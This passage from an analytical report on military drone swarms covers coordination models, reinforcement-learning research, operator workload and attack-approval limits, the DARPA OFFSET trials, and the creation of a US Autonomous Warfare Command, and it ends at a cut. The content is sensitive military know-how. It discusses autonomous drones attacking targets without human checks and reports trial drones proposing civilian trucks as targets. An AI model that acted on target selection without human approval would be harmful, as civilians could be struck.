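|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised | 200 | 400 | 200 |
| Hierarchical | 200 | 400 | 20 |
| Every drone to every other | 9,900 | 39,800 | 198 |
| Every drone to six neighbours | 600 | 1,200 | 12 |
| Emergent, by camera only | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Doubling the size of the swarm roughly quadruples the traffic when every drone exchanges messages with every other, but only doubles it in the other arrangements that use radio. Squad leaders spread the traffic out so that no single station has to handle 200 messages, but they do not reduce the total.

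The figure of 9,900 messages overstates the load on the radio if one transmission can reach every drone. *s³* (2026), a study of cooperating software agents, counts a broadcast as one message sent and as one message delivered for each recipient. By that method, if each of 100 drones broadcasts once to the other 99, the swarm sends 100 messages and receives 9,900. But broadcasting to a whole swarm takes more power than reaching a neighbour, and an enemy can detect a strong signal more easily.

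The figure of 600 messages understates the load because it covers only one round. If the drones fly in a roughly circular cluster, a message needs about ten relays to get from one edge to the other. An auction in which every drone has to receive the winning bid could therefore take ten rounds and 6,000 messages. This removes much of the saving, although short-range messages on opposite sides of the swarm can still travel at the same time.

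A swarm can use more than one coordination model. Scharre thinks the best swarm would use bandwidth when it is available and switch to decentralised decisions when it isn't. A swarm could also use different models at different levels, with emergent coordination for local movement, a central planner for dividing up the area, and people setting the overall strategy.

### Coordination that drones learn

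In all the methods above, an engineer writes the rules. Much recent research uses reinforcement learning to produce them instead, usually through centralised training with decentralised execution. Training takes place in a simulator, where the training program has full information and scores the team as a whole. Each drone then flies with its own copy of the learned rules, using only what it can observe and what its neighbours send.

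*Communication-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Cooperative UAV Deployment* (2026) applies this to a task in which drones spread out to provide coverage. With restricted communication and no coordinator, the drones were competitive with an upper limit calculated by conventional optimisation. The training also carried over to teams of other sizes.

*Network Distributed Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Consensus Control of Quadcopters* (2026) tested much larger groups. The researchers trained a planner on only three quadcopters and ran it on groups of up to 250 without retraining, and the errors stayed low. Each quadcopter communicated with two neighbours, so a group of 250 sent 500 messages a round, compared with 62,250 if each had communicated with all the others. Agreeing on how to move is simpler than agreeing on who attacks what, so the result doesn't show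 that target assignment would scale as well.

In *Decentralized End-to-End Multi-AAV Pursuit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained simulated drones to chase and surround a moving target among obstacles. Earlier methods often gave the drones exact obstacle positions, which a real drone would not have. In this study each drone worked from raw laser scans, and success rates were still competitive with those of methods that used the extra information.

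Drones can also learn what to tell each other. In *s³*, teams of four agents explored sets of rooms, and the teams that could send messages overlapped about half as much as the teams that could not. These were software agents, so the experiment supports the value of learned messages but provides little evidence about radio communication. Designers can also put language models on the drones. *LLM-Enabled UAV Dispatch* (2026), a survey, describes a shift from sending raw figures, such as position and speed, to short messages with a meaning. A drone might report that it has finished the north side and found one vehicle. This could save bandwidth, but two drones may interpret the same phrase differently, which could not happen with a coordinate.

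This research is weakest on jamming. *AC-MASAC* (2026) trained mixed groups of drones on easy tasks before hard ones, and their final score was about 82 per cent higher than with the same method without that sequence. The main experiments assumed perfect communication. In additional tests the drones still coordinated when 10 to 20 per cent of messages were lost, but the evidence was qualitative, and a jammer close to its target can block far more than a fifth of the traffic. *Value-Aware Prediction for Robust Multi-Agent Coordination Under Communication Loss* (2026) addresses lost messages directly and suggests trials on physical drone swarms as a natural next step.

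### Chinese research on coordination

Public sources give more detail on how many drones a Chinese truck can launch than on how the drones then coordinate. In *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare* (2025), Timothy Ditter of the American research organisation CNA surveyed Chinese military and technical writing from roughly 2019 to 2024. He found that China came late to swarms, partly because its early drone research was scattered across the armed forces and the defence industry. The work is still spread across many institutions. A Chinese engineering journal listed the Academy of Military Science, the National Defence University, the Air Force Engineering University and institutes in the aviation and shipbuilding industries among those involved.

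Ditter describes two launcher tests by CETC, China's state electronics group. A Nanjing university institute reported the first in 2020. The test used a vehicle that could launch 48 fixed-wing drones at a time and a helicopter that released others in the air. The drones flew in formation, changed formation, watched the ground and carried out precision strikes. In May 2021 state television showed a launcher for up to 200 drones. An air force professor interviewed in the broadcast called it a very important step towards a "true swarm", which suggests he didn't think China had one yet.

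Neither test shows which coordination model the drones used. Drones can change formation on a preset schedule, on orders from a central computer or by flocking rules, and the result looks much the same on film. Later Chinese descriptions are more specific. The "autonomous negotiation" that Xiang Xiaojia described in the January 2026 test sounds like consensus, perhaps an auction, and CETC's phrase "collective emergence" belongs to the emergent model. Both models suit a military that expects heavy jamming, as China's would in a war over Taiwan, the setting for much of the writing Ditter surveyed. But these descriptions were meant for television viewers or trade readers, and a swarm that negotiates when it has a signal may well have a central planner too.

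### Does surviving jamming make a swarm harder to predict?

Swarm behaviour seems hardest to foresee under the models that need the least radio communication. Scharre makes this argument more cautiously. A fully decentralised swarm has no central controller, so an enemy cannot cripple or hijack it all at once. But the side using it may find it harder to control, because its specific actions "would not necessarily be predictable in advance".

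Reynolds wrote every rule in his flocking simulation, yet he did not know how a run would turn out until he watched it. He complained that "these darn boids seem to have a mind of their own!" ("Boids" was his name for the simulated birds.) The simulation was completely deterministic apart from its random starting positions. He could reproduce those exactly and replay a run, but a commander cannot reproduce the wind or the enemy's actions.

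One drone's code can reveal less about a centralised swarm than about an emergent one, even though the emergent swarm survives jamming better. In a centralised swarm, an ordinary drone's code amounts to "go where the planner sends you", which reveals almost nothing about the group, so an engineer would have to read the planner's code. In Reynolds's flock, each bird contains all the flock's rules, but there is often no shortcut from the rules to the result, and the engineer has to run the whole group to find out. Working backwards is no easier, as designers still have no general method for turning a desired group behaviour into rules for one member.

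*A review of probabilistic macroscopic models for swarm robotic systems* finds that a swarm's collective behaviour is statistically predictable even when each robot behaves partly at random. Researchers can model the group from the program of a single robot, which the review illustrates with experiments in which robots foraged or worked together to pull sticks. By the same reasoning, a commander might know that a swarm will find about four-fifths of the vehicles in a valley within an hour, without knowing which drone will find which. That is enough to decide how many drones to send, but not much help to someone who needs to be sure that none of them will attack a vehicle in a village.

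Some groups need little or no radio and are still easy to predict. In *Network Distributed Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 250 quadcopters each exchanged messages with two neighbours and reliably did what their designers intended. A salvo on preset routes needs no messages after launch and is more predictable than any swarm. Reynolds noticed that his simulated flocks settled into a steady and rather sterile pattern when left alone, and that their movement became complex when they met obstacles.

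Swarms therefore seem to become less predictable more because drones respond to things their commander can't see than because they do without radio. Jamming makes this worse, because the commander can't tell which links still work. In the auction example, one broken link changed two of the three assignments, even though the drones' program and flight times stayed the same. Swarms that have to adapt under jamming, which are the ones armed forces most want, do give up some predictability to do so. This can even be useful, since the enemy has to predict the swarm too. Scharre gives the example of the American and British paratroopers who were scattered across Normandy in 1944. The scattered drop wrecked the Allies' detailed plans, but the Germans found the small groups almost impossible to counter.

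This evidence is indirect. A more direct test would fly the same mission under each of the four models, jam them all equally, and compare the results with what engineers had forecast. Learned coordination would complicate that test. A trained drone's rules are millions of numbers in a neural network, so an engineer may be unable to predict the behaviour of one drone from its code, let alone a hundred. A trained central planner poses the same problem, and could make a centralised swarm as hard to predict as a flock while remaining as easy to jam as any other centralised swarm.

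## How one person commands a swarm

When nobody steers the drones, a commander still has to decide the objective, the area, the time limit, the permitted targets, the losses to accept and when to stop. The drones coordinate everything else among themselves. For example, a commander might order forty drones to destroy the rocket launchers in a valley, stay west of the river, finish by 05:40, attack nothing within 300 metres of a house, break off after losing fifteen drones, and return at once when signalled.

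These limits work only if the software applies them correctly. In the June 2026 Swarm Forge trial, some drones proposed civilian pickup trucks as targets, even though the trucks stood outside the area set for the operation. InternetUA relays an official's explanation that the drones had fallen back on earlier training to spot white Toyota Hiluxes in the desert. The trucks in the trial were white Chevrolets. Either the area limit or the list of permitted targets should have ruled them out, but human commanders had to do so.

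Jamming weakens some limits more than others. It can block a stop order, but a time limit still works because each drone has its own clock. A commander who expects jamming can therefore set a short time limit so that the drones stop even if no order reaches them. A limit on losses is harder to apply, because the other drones can't tell whether a drone that stops transmitting has crashed or is being jammed. If six drones lose contact with the other thirty-four and count them as lost, they may break off too early. If they don't count them as lost, they may carry on long after the swarm has passed its limit.

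### How many drones one person can manage

"Fan-out" is the number of robots that one person can supervise to an acceptable standard. The usual formula uses neglect time, which is how long a robot works well without attention, and interaction time, which is how long the operator needs to check the robot and give it a new instruction.

Machines per operator = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

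If a drone works well alone for 60 seconds (the neglect time) and each instruction takes 10 seconds (the interaction time), one operator can handle seven drones, attending to the other six before the first needs help again. Doubling the neglect time raises the total to 13, while doubling the interaction time cuts it to four.

The formula is optimistic, because it assumes the drones need help one at a time and the operator can switch between them instantly. If the operator needs another five seconds to remember what each drone was doing, the limit falls from seven drones to five. But the formula also treats every drone as a separate machine, whereas the operator of a swarm can instruct a whole group at once. The limit then applies to groups, and an operator who can handle seven groups of twenty commands 140 drones. This is the main reason to think one person could command a hundred or more.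 Combat practice is far from this, since Swarmer's crews in Ukraine typically have three people for three drones.

Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, point out that fan-out varies widely with the task, the controls and the swarm's behaviour. They also tested the effect of changes in swarm size, which the formula leaves out but which happen when drones crash or join. Thirty-four people watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours, flocking by Reynolds's rules. One drone vanished in each clip, and the viewers reported its colour and rated their workload.

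When the swarm had just shrunk by two drones, viewers generally found the work at least as hard as with an unchanged swarm of the same size. When it had just grown by two, they found it at least as easy. This pattern disappeared when the swarm changed by eight or more drones, but viewers then became less accurate after increases and more accurate after decreases. For an operator who loses drones one by one, the work may therefore ease less than the formula implies. The differences were small, though, and a computer could easily report a missing drone. Hunt and colleagues expect real operators to spend more of their time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems.

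### Approving attacks

If a person must approve every attack, the number of decisions sets a separate limit. If 200 drones each find one target every ten minutes, together they find 20 a minute, which leaves three seconds per decision. That is hardly enough time to recognise a vehicle in a blurred picture, let alone to look for civilians around it. The table is based on the same rate of discovery and allows 30 seconds for a proper check.

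| Drones | Targets found per minute | Seconds available per decision, one operator | Operators needed at 30 seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 60 | 1 |
| 20 | 2 | 30 | 1 |
| 50 | 5 | 12 | 3 |
| 200 | 20 | 3 | 10 |

A single operator with 200 drones would decide on two targets a minute while the queue grew by 18. After ten minutes, 180 targets would be waiting, and many would have moved.

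Better software can raise fan-out and make this second problem worse. If drones can fly alone for longer, each needs less attention and one person can manage more of them. But if they also find targets faster, that person has more decisions to make and can properly approve attacks for fewer drones. An operator who spends only three seconds on each decision to keep up can do little except agree, much like the person in the philosopher Thomas Simpson's example who can only say yes. A fight between two swarms could leave even less time.

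Some methods reduce the number of decisions without removing the person. Software can merge reports when several drones find the same vehicle, and an operator can approve an attack on a whole column of tanks at once. A commander can also approve a type of target in advance, as in Kupriienko's example of ten drones sent into a marked area to hunt tanks. Advance approval eliminates the queue of decisions, but only because nobody checks the individual targets.

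Auterion's demonstration in Maryland, which Bloomberg reported in August 2026, left much more to the operator. All judgement about whether to use force came before the operator pressed the button, and after that the five drones mostly just steered.

This division of work is clear, but the operator had to pick one point on the tank for each drone, so the human work grew with the number of drones. At two seconds a point, 200 drones would take almost seven minutes, and it would be tempting to let software pick the points, and then the tank. Lorenz Meier, Auterion's chief executive, said that a human commander currently always checks a target that AI has found, but that the technology can already carry out the whole process without a person. He called whether to keep a person involved a political decision.

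### One commander and a hundred robots

The most detailed public measurements of someone commanding a large swarm come from OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a programme that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran from 2017 to 2021. Roughly every six months, teams took small drones and ground robots to military training sites, most of them mock towns. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes one team's system, whose developers used the last exercise to test whether a single operator could command more than 150 vehicles. A team led by the defence contractor Raytheon BBN built another system, CCAST, for one operator and up to 250 vehicles, according to *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023). The measurements of the operators are still useful, although the vehicles are now dated.

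*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports on CCAST's two commanders at the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. Each commander sat in a room wearing a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town but no direct view of the vehicles. The team had written a mission plan beforehand, which the commander triggered phase by phase. The commander could also issue extra orders, such as inspecting the outside of a building. Unless the commander named particular vehicles, a central computer called the dispatcher chose suitable ones nearby. The vehicles planned their own routes.

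Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and the noise in the room. Software used these measurements to estimate the commander's workload every five seconds on a scale of 0 to 100, with 60 or more counting as overload. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (3.1 per cent) were overloads, which amounts to about half an hour in total. The longest unbroken overload lasted 3 minutes 35 seconds. Adams and colleagues conclude that one person can command the swarm.

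Two of the commander's worst overloads came from trying to understand what the swarm was doing. The highest workload estimate came on 16 November, seven minutes into a mission, when the commander was trying to find out which vehicles were still stuck over the launch area and whether the ones coming back had finished their tasks or been "killed" in the exercise. The longest overload came later that morning, while the commander was working out how many vehicles were still active and how many drones needed new batteries. Giving orders also raised the workload, especially when the commander chose individual vehicles.

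The "Yes!" calls for caution, because both commanders had helped to build the system and spent three to eight hours a week using its controls. The headset also left no room for an eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues estimated visual workload using an average from a model of a different task. That fixed average could not rise when a commander suddenly had more to look at, and one commander considered vision the largest part of the job, at 35 per cent. The true rate of overload may therefore have been higher.

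Stress probably inflated some of the estimates, because it affects heart rate and breathing. Senior visitors watched the first 35 minutes of the mission on 16 November, and the commander reported very high stress at the time. Overloads made up 16 per cent of the estimates in that period, compared with less than 5 per cent afterwards. The commander was also doing more than usual, because the team wanted to keep as many vehicles moving as possible.

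The figure of a hundred robots on 16 November includes simulated vehicles. The commander had 91 real vehicles that day and used 74 of them while the visitors were there. After they left, the team added 30 simulated vehicles, and the commander deployed 103 different vehicles over the rest of the mission. The drones' batteries lasted only 10 to 20 minutes, so many drones were on the ground at any moment. Other people changed the batteries, watched for accidents, ran the dispatcher and walked around with a device that "revived" drones. The next day the mobile-phone network linking the vehicles kept failing, and nothing took off for more than half an hour.

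The study is good evidence that an expert can direct about a hundred robots by working with groups and a prepared plan. It is much weaker evidence that a tired soldier could do so under fire. It also provides little evidence about approving attacks, because the commander did not have to judge from a poor picture whether someone was a civilian. Printed tags stood in for enemies, civilians and bombs, and the robots identified each one by reading its code.

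### When it is better to wait

A swarm needs time to settle after an order, and a new order that arrives too soon can make it perform worse than if the operator had waited. Researchers call this "neglect benevolence". Suppose an operator tells a flock of drones to turn north and, when half have turned, tells it to go east. The drones start the second turn from different headings, and some may lose sight of their neighbours and split off. If the operator had waited another twenty seconds, the flock would have turned together. Swarms that divide targets by auction can have a similar problem, because each new list of targets restarts some of the bidding.

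In the fan-out formula, a drone can tolerate time without attention up to a point. Neglect benevolence means that such time can be useful. It is hard for the operator to know how long to wait, because a swarm that is still settling can look much like one that is stuck.

OFFSET's commanders faced this choice every time they launched many vehicles at once. Some vehicles blocked one another, and each blocked vehicle looked for a new route by itself. The commander usually waited while they did this. If a blockage lasted, the commander could send a "Nudge", which moved the vehicle a set distance before it planned again. On the day of the visit, the commander stepped in earlier than usual to get the swarm out over the town, and became overloaded within the first five minutes. Later orders to larger groups caused more blockages. Adams and colleagues did not run the same mission with a more patient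 commander, so nobody knows whether waiting would have been faster, but their account does show how early intervention can create more work for the commander.

### Orders in ordinary language

The Pentagon is now paying for software that would make such orders easier to give. In January 2026 its Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, helped launch a competition with up to $100 million in awards for an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator. According to DIU (2026), the software should turn a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into instructions for vehicles of any make. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, wants orders to state "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities". Breaking Defense (2026) describes the orchestrator as an AI go-between that would, in theory,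 let a service member without special training command a group of vehicles, whereas OFFSET's commanders had worked on their system for four years.

On 19 November 2026, the Pentagon announced that the programme had advanced and described software that lets one operator direct a mixed fleet, according to Newsroom America's summary, *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). A Navy SEAL involved in the work said the new capabilities would "cut operator workload". The summary gives no number of vehicles, error rate or workload measurement, so for now the announcement is better evidence of the Pentagon's aims than of the software's performance. The Pentagon will publish results only when the competition ends.

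Giving orders in ordinary language should shorten interaction time and so raise fan-out, but it adds a step at which an order's meaning can change. "Keep clear of the village" doesn't specify a distance, or whether a drone may fly over the village to reach a target beyond it. A soldier could ask, but the software has to turn the phrase into coordinates. It could show the operator the resulting boundary on a map before launch, much as a soldier repeats an order back, though checking the map would use up some of the time saved.

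Donovan also wants a person who "always maintains a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why". This may be the hardest requirement to meet. OFFSET's longest overload came when a commander was trying to work out which vehicles were still active, a much simpler task.

### How far the comparison with mission command holds

An order to a swarm leaves the method open, as mission command does, but the two differ when the task stops serving its purpose. The platoon in the earlier example has to keep the enemy off a bridge until dawn, and its lieutenant knows that the bridge matters because it leads to the town. If the enemy starts to cross at a ford a kilometre upstream, the lieutenant moves the platoon there or radios for new orders. A swarm ordered to attack military vehicles on the bridge will keep watching the bridge, even though it is empty.

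Designers could give the swarm a broader goal, such as minimising the number of vehicles that reach the far bank. It would then respond to the crossing at the ford, but it might also attack trucks full of refugees unless another rule excluded them. *A Framework for Safely Scaling Multi-Agent Teams*, an Australian Army journal article, explains that this gap keeps appearing because people's goals are largely qualitative and a machine's must be quantitative. Somebody therefore has to translate an aim such as "protect the town" into something the machine can count.

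A swarm can show a kind of initiative within those numbers. Drones mapping an area can cover for a lost member, as a good platoon would. Unlike a platoon, though, they will keep mapping after the battle has moved elsewhere, unless someone has specified what would make the map useless.

James Johnson, a strategic studies lecturer at the University of Aberdeen, goes further in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022), arguing that machines cannot fill the human role in mission command. He was writing about AI in command generally, not about swarms. He starts from the premise that mission command depends on trust, a shared outlook and two-way communication, much of it unspoken. Junior leaders interpret the plan and tell their superiors where it is wrong.

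Johnson thinks AI is badly suited to this because it learns patterns from past data, while an enemy who wants to win will change the rules or invent new ones. People can reason from very little evidence to the most likely explanation of something new. They also care about mercy and restraint, which he thinks no designer can fully encode in an algorithm's goal. One of his examples is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly refused to trust an automated warning of a missile attack.

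He also worries about what AI will do to the human chain of command. Generals with live information from the battlefield may direct small units from far away, becoming what he calls "tactical generals". Junior officers would then get less practice making their own decisions, which they would need most when jamming cut them off from headquarters. Swarms could strengthen this temptation, since a headquarters with a working link could redirect a hundred drones without going through a captain or a lieutenant.

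A reasonable reply is that the lieutenant can command the swarm rather than be replaced by it, giving it tasks small and short enough for their purpose to remain valid until they end. Searching a valley for twenty minutes takes far less understanding of a war than leading a platoon through a week of it. Johnson would probably accept only part of this, because he argues that even routine tasks need human initiative in fast-moving combat and that small tactical decisions can have strategic effects. A ceasefire could also begin during a twenty-minute search, so even a short task could lose its purpose before it ends.

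Johnson was also discussing narrow systems built for particular tasks, whereas language models can now interpret a qualitative order, return questions about its purpose and suggest an alternative when it no longer makes sense. This weakens the claim that software cannot work with a purpose at all, though it doesn't show that software would do so reliably while an enemy was trying to deceive it. A small drone may also be unable to run a capable model on board, in which case jamming would cut it off from the model that interprets its orders.

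The comparison with mission command therefore holds fairly well for method but poorly for purpose. A careful commander has to spell out in the order much of what a lieutenant would infer, including the ford, the refugees and the ceasefire. Good orders to a swarm may need to be longer than orders to a platoon, even though the new software is supposed to make them quicker to give.

Another approach is the Chinese notion of "command by intervention", in which the machines proceed by themselves and the commander steps in only to correct them. The difference matters when the commander is too busy to respond. In the earlier example, the operator can properly check only 20 of the 200 targets that the 200 drones find in ten minutes. If every attack needs approval, the drones hold off on the other 180 for the time being, but under command by intervention they attack all 180 unchecked.

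## Separate drone commands or drones in every unit

An armed force must decide who owns its swarms, trains their crews and chooses where they fight. It can assign this work to a separate branch or command, which keeps the drones and specialists together and sends them where they are most useful, or it can give drones to the battalions, ships and squadrons it already has. The United States, Ukraine and Russia are each doing some of both.

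### Concentrating drones or spreading them out

Suppose an army has 40 swarms and 40 battalions, and 10 of the battalions are fighting. If each battalion owns one swarm, 10 swarms fight and 30 sit idle. If a central command owns them all, it can send four to each battalion in the fight. But a battalion under attack at a river crossing can launch its own swarm within minutes, and a swarm that arrives from a central pool two hours later may be useless.

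A shortage of skilled people is another reason to have a separate drone command. An army with 80 good drone programmers could put two in every battalion, where they would probably spend most of their time on repairs. If it put all 80 in one place, they could rewrite the software whenever the enemy changed its jamming, and send the new version to everyone. Swarms also favour a single command, because drones can share out targets only if they exchange messages in the same format. Two battalions that buy different drones may end up with swarms that cannot work together. In an article republished by Common Dreams, Senator Roger Wicker, who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, similarly argues that a single command "would standardize the way the entire armed services use unmanned systems".

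The best argument for putting drones in every unit is that a swarm can't detect when its task has stopped serving its purpose. A battalion commander is better placed than a specialist at a distant headquarters to notice that the enemy is crossing at the ford instead of the bridge. Troops who train with a swarm also learn how it behaves, such as how long it needs to settle after an order. Brandon Carr of the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, says many robots will become part of a soldier's personal equipment, and he wants the services to deploy them at their lowest levels.

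The arguments for concentrating drones mostly concern buying them, writing software and training crews, while the arguments for spreading them out mostly concern using them in a fight. An army could therefore prepare swarms centrally and hand them to local commanders for battle. But the commander who answers for the fight would have little say over the software or the crew's training. If the swarm attacked the wrong truck, the commander and the people who prepared it could disagree over whether the preparation or the order was at fault.

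### How many people a swarm needs

The right structure also depends on the swarm's size. Swarmer's typical mission in Ukraine needs three people and three drones, which an ordinary infantry company can absorb, but a swarm of 200 drones would be harder to accommodate.

Suppose the 200 drones are quadcopters that fly for 15 minutes on a battery. To keep them all in the air, the crew has to change about 13 batteries a minute, which takes 27 people if each change takes two minutes. At the rates used in the last section, the unit also needs ten people to approve attacks. That makes 37 people, about a platoon, not counting those who drive trucks, repair drones or guard the launch site. Keeping only 50 drones in the air would cut the total to ten.

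A platoon that ran the larger swarm would have nobody left to do anything else. This is a good reason to give large swarms their own units, as armies did with tanks. John Bolen proposed such units in 2025, calling them "swarm manoeuvre groups". (The staffing figures above are illustrative and are not his.) Such a unit would need infantry close by, because flying drones cannot hold a village, search a house or take a prisoner. Somebody would have to decide whether the infantry commander or the swarm's commander was in charge.

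Fixed-wing drones stay up longer than quadcopters, and one-way attack drones never need a new battery, so crews could become much smaller. Most of the remaining crew would then be approving attacks, and an army short of people would have a strong incentive to cut those jobs next.

### How the United States arrived at a separate command

The Pentagon first tried to spread drones through its existing units. In April 2025 the Department of Defense (2025) ordered the Army to put unmanned systems in every division by the end of 2026. The Pentagon also had a programme, Replicator, begun under President Biden to buy and field large numbers of cheap, disposable autonomous systems in under two years. It dissolved Replicator in 2025 after technical and purchasing problems, according to DefenseScoop's *Senate pushes DOD to create new combatant command for unmanned systems* (2026).

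Its successor, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, sits inside Special Operations Command, which oversees American commandos. Inside Government Contracts' *The Pentagon's New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare* (2026) explains that the group is there because the command can buy equipment quickly and work across the services. In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress to raise the group's budget from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) suggests this would be the largest one-year rise for any defence programme or office.

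Most of that money, more than $53 billion, depended on a reconciliation bill, a budget measure that the Senate can pass by a simple majority. Defense One's *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* (2026) reports that the leading senators on the committee that normally controls spending opposed this route. House appropriators backed about $1 billion through the ordinary budget, less than 2 per cent of the request.

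Plans for the organisation changed almost as quickly as the budget. On 29 April Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a House committee that the Pentagon would soon announce a "sub-unified command", a permanent headquarters inside one of the combatant commands. These direct American forces in a region, such as the Pacific, or for a function, such as transport. Special Operations Command seemed most likely to house the new headquarters. But Southern Command, which covers Latin America, had set up an autonomous warfare command a few days earlier, and the Pentagon would not say whether Hegseth meant that one.

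In June the Senate Armed Services Committee went further and proposed a full combatant command under a four-star general. Its members had also considered either creating a new military service or leaving drones to the existing ones. An official described the debate as "very long, very spirited and very useful" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*.

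Committee staff drew their main lesson from Replicator, which had bought drones without settling how to turn them into trained units a commander could use, a step armed forces call "force generation". One staffer told DefenseScoop that the command would centralise this work early on and pass it back to the services "sometime in the future". This is probably the best case for a separate command, because separation is only a way to get started and drones belong with the forces that fight.

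The bill allows the Pentagon to create the command but does not require it to, although the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the provision as a mandate. The Senate Armed Services Committee wrote in its summary that the bill permits the command. Senator Tim Kaine, who voted for this amendment but against the bill, also called the amendment "permissive, not mandatory".

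### Autonomous Warfare Command and Project Agincourt

Hegseth announced Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026 in a speech at the Marine Corps base in Quantico, Virginia. The command is to have a four-star commander and "service-like authorities", with a target date of 1 October 2027, according to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). It would be the twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*).

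The command's "service-like authorities" matter more than its commander's rank. In the American system, the services recruit, train and equip people, and the combatant commands use them. A combatant command without powers of its own has to ask the Army or Navy for what it needs. Special Operations Command is the main exception, since it has its own budget and can buy special equipment. Hegseth seems to want something similar for drones, but the Pentagon and Congress have yet to agree on which powers the command will have.

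A team called Project Agincourt is preparing for the command's creation. Hegseth named it after the battle of 1415 in which English archers with cheap longbows beat a larger French army. Its chief executive is Owen West, a Marine veteran and former Goldman Sachs energy trader who took leave from running the Defense Innovation Unit. Its chief operating officer is Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief petty officer who led the development of unmanned boats, aircraft and other systems for a special operations unit. Both report directly to Hegseth.

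The services began to follow within days. On 1 October the acting Army secretary, Adam Telle, ordered a new Army Futures and Autonomous Systems Command (FASCOM). Scanlon (2026), in *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare*, reports that the Army's vice chief of staff is responsible for establishing it. Telle's memo ordering the command also called for autonomous forces in at least six parts of the Army, including aviation, armour and supply, and for drone specialists in "all applicable Army units", according to Demarest (2026), in *Army creates autonomy command amid Hegseth's robo-warfare push*.

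On 14 October Hegseth said that every service would set up a component command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*). A component is the part of a service that works under a combatant command. The components could carry standards and training from the centre to ordinary units, but they could also add another layer of headquarters between a battalion and its drones.

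A week later, West and Strasiser published an open letter promising to give front-line units money and control over buying decisions. They will judge success by how quickly a battlefield problem leads to a solution that the force can produce at scale, according to *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). A central command that decentralises buying is unusual. This arrangement suits individually piloted drones, because their pilots are the first to learn what no longer works. Swarms are a poorer fit unless the central command also sets a common message format, since units may otherwise choose drones that cannot coordinate with those of other units.

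On 30 November, West and Strasiser sent senior leaders a one-page memo that set deadlines. Vincent (2026) obtained the memo and reported on it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

| Deadline | What Project Agincourt has to do |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Send guidance to the forces and direct the services on robotics careers |
| 31 December 2026 | Confer with Congress on buying powers and service-like authorities |
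| 7 January 2027 | Nominate the first permanent commander |
| 1 October 2027 | Reach initial operational capability, when the command can begin part of its work |

Under the memo, if Congress passes no law, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". He can delegate only powers he already has, so a command built this way would probably have less control over budgets and careers than the one he announced. Defense One's *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* (2026) warned on 25 October that funding and the way the forces are organised could hinder the command.

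West and Strasiser say the command's mission is mainly to build and sustain affordable drones with industry and adapt them quickly. They also mention delivering "persistent combat power", but don't say who would command a swarm in battle. According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate draft would have the command train forces and write doctrine, while "operational employment" would go through the other combatant commands. If the Pentagon follows that model, Autonomous Warfare Command would prepare the drones for a Pacific war, and a general in the Pacific would direct them.

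### Objections to the American plan

The critics quoted by Common Dreams were responding to the Senate's proposal, before Hegseth's speech, but most of their objections also apply to his version. Jennifer Kavanagh of Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours a smaller American military role abroad, expects a new headquarters to duplicate others' work. Justin Logan of the libertarian Cato Institute points out that Hegseth wants 20 per cent fewer four-star generals and is now creating a post for another. In December 2025 the Pentagon had considered cutting its combatant commands from eleven to eight.

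Logan also predicts that the command would become an advocate for robots. Other commands also argue for more of what they do, but the risk is greater for one organised around a type of equipment, because its commander would have little reason to say that a problem needed artillery instead.

The objection most relevant to swarms comes from David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who heads the Mitchell Institute. He thinks central control would make drones "less responsive to the commanders who need them most" and create a gap between organisations that an enemy could exploit. His institute takes money from weapons contractors and has long promoted air power, so he is not a neutral judge of a plan that could take drones from the Air Force. His objection is still sound if the new command keeps control of drones in battle, but it is much weaker if the command only prepares them.

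Carr's objection that drones will become personal equipment is stronger for small systems than for large ones. It applies well to a quadcopter carried in a rucksack but poorly to a truck that launches dozens of drones at a time.

Supporters may find it hardest to answer the objection that the command would not be temporary. Their best argument is that it would hand its work back to the services once drone adoption was under way. Dan Grazier of the Stimson Center expects the command to create entrenched interests with a stake in its survival, and Gary Sampson, a retired Marine officer, says that functions and staff tend to outlive the headquarters that housed them. The Senate staff gave no date for the handover, and the November deadlines do not include one.

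Doing nothing also has drawbacks. In *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*, the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) concedes that the United States "has been slow to field these capabilities at scale". The existing services had years to do this and mostly failed, which supports the case for some central push. However, the memo gave a single official authority over drone purchases, and that might provide the push without a twelfth command.

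### Ukraine and Russia

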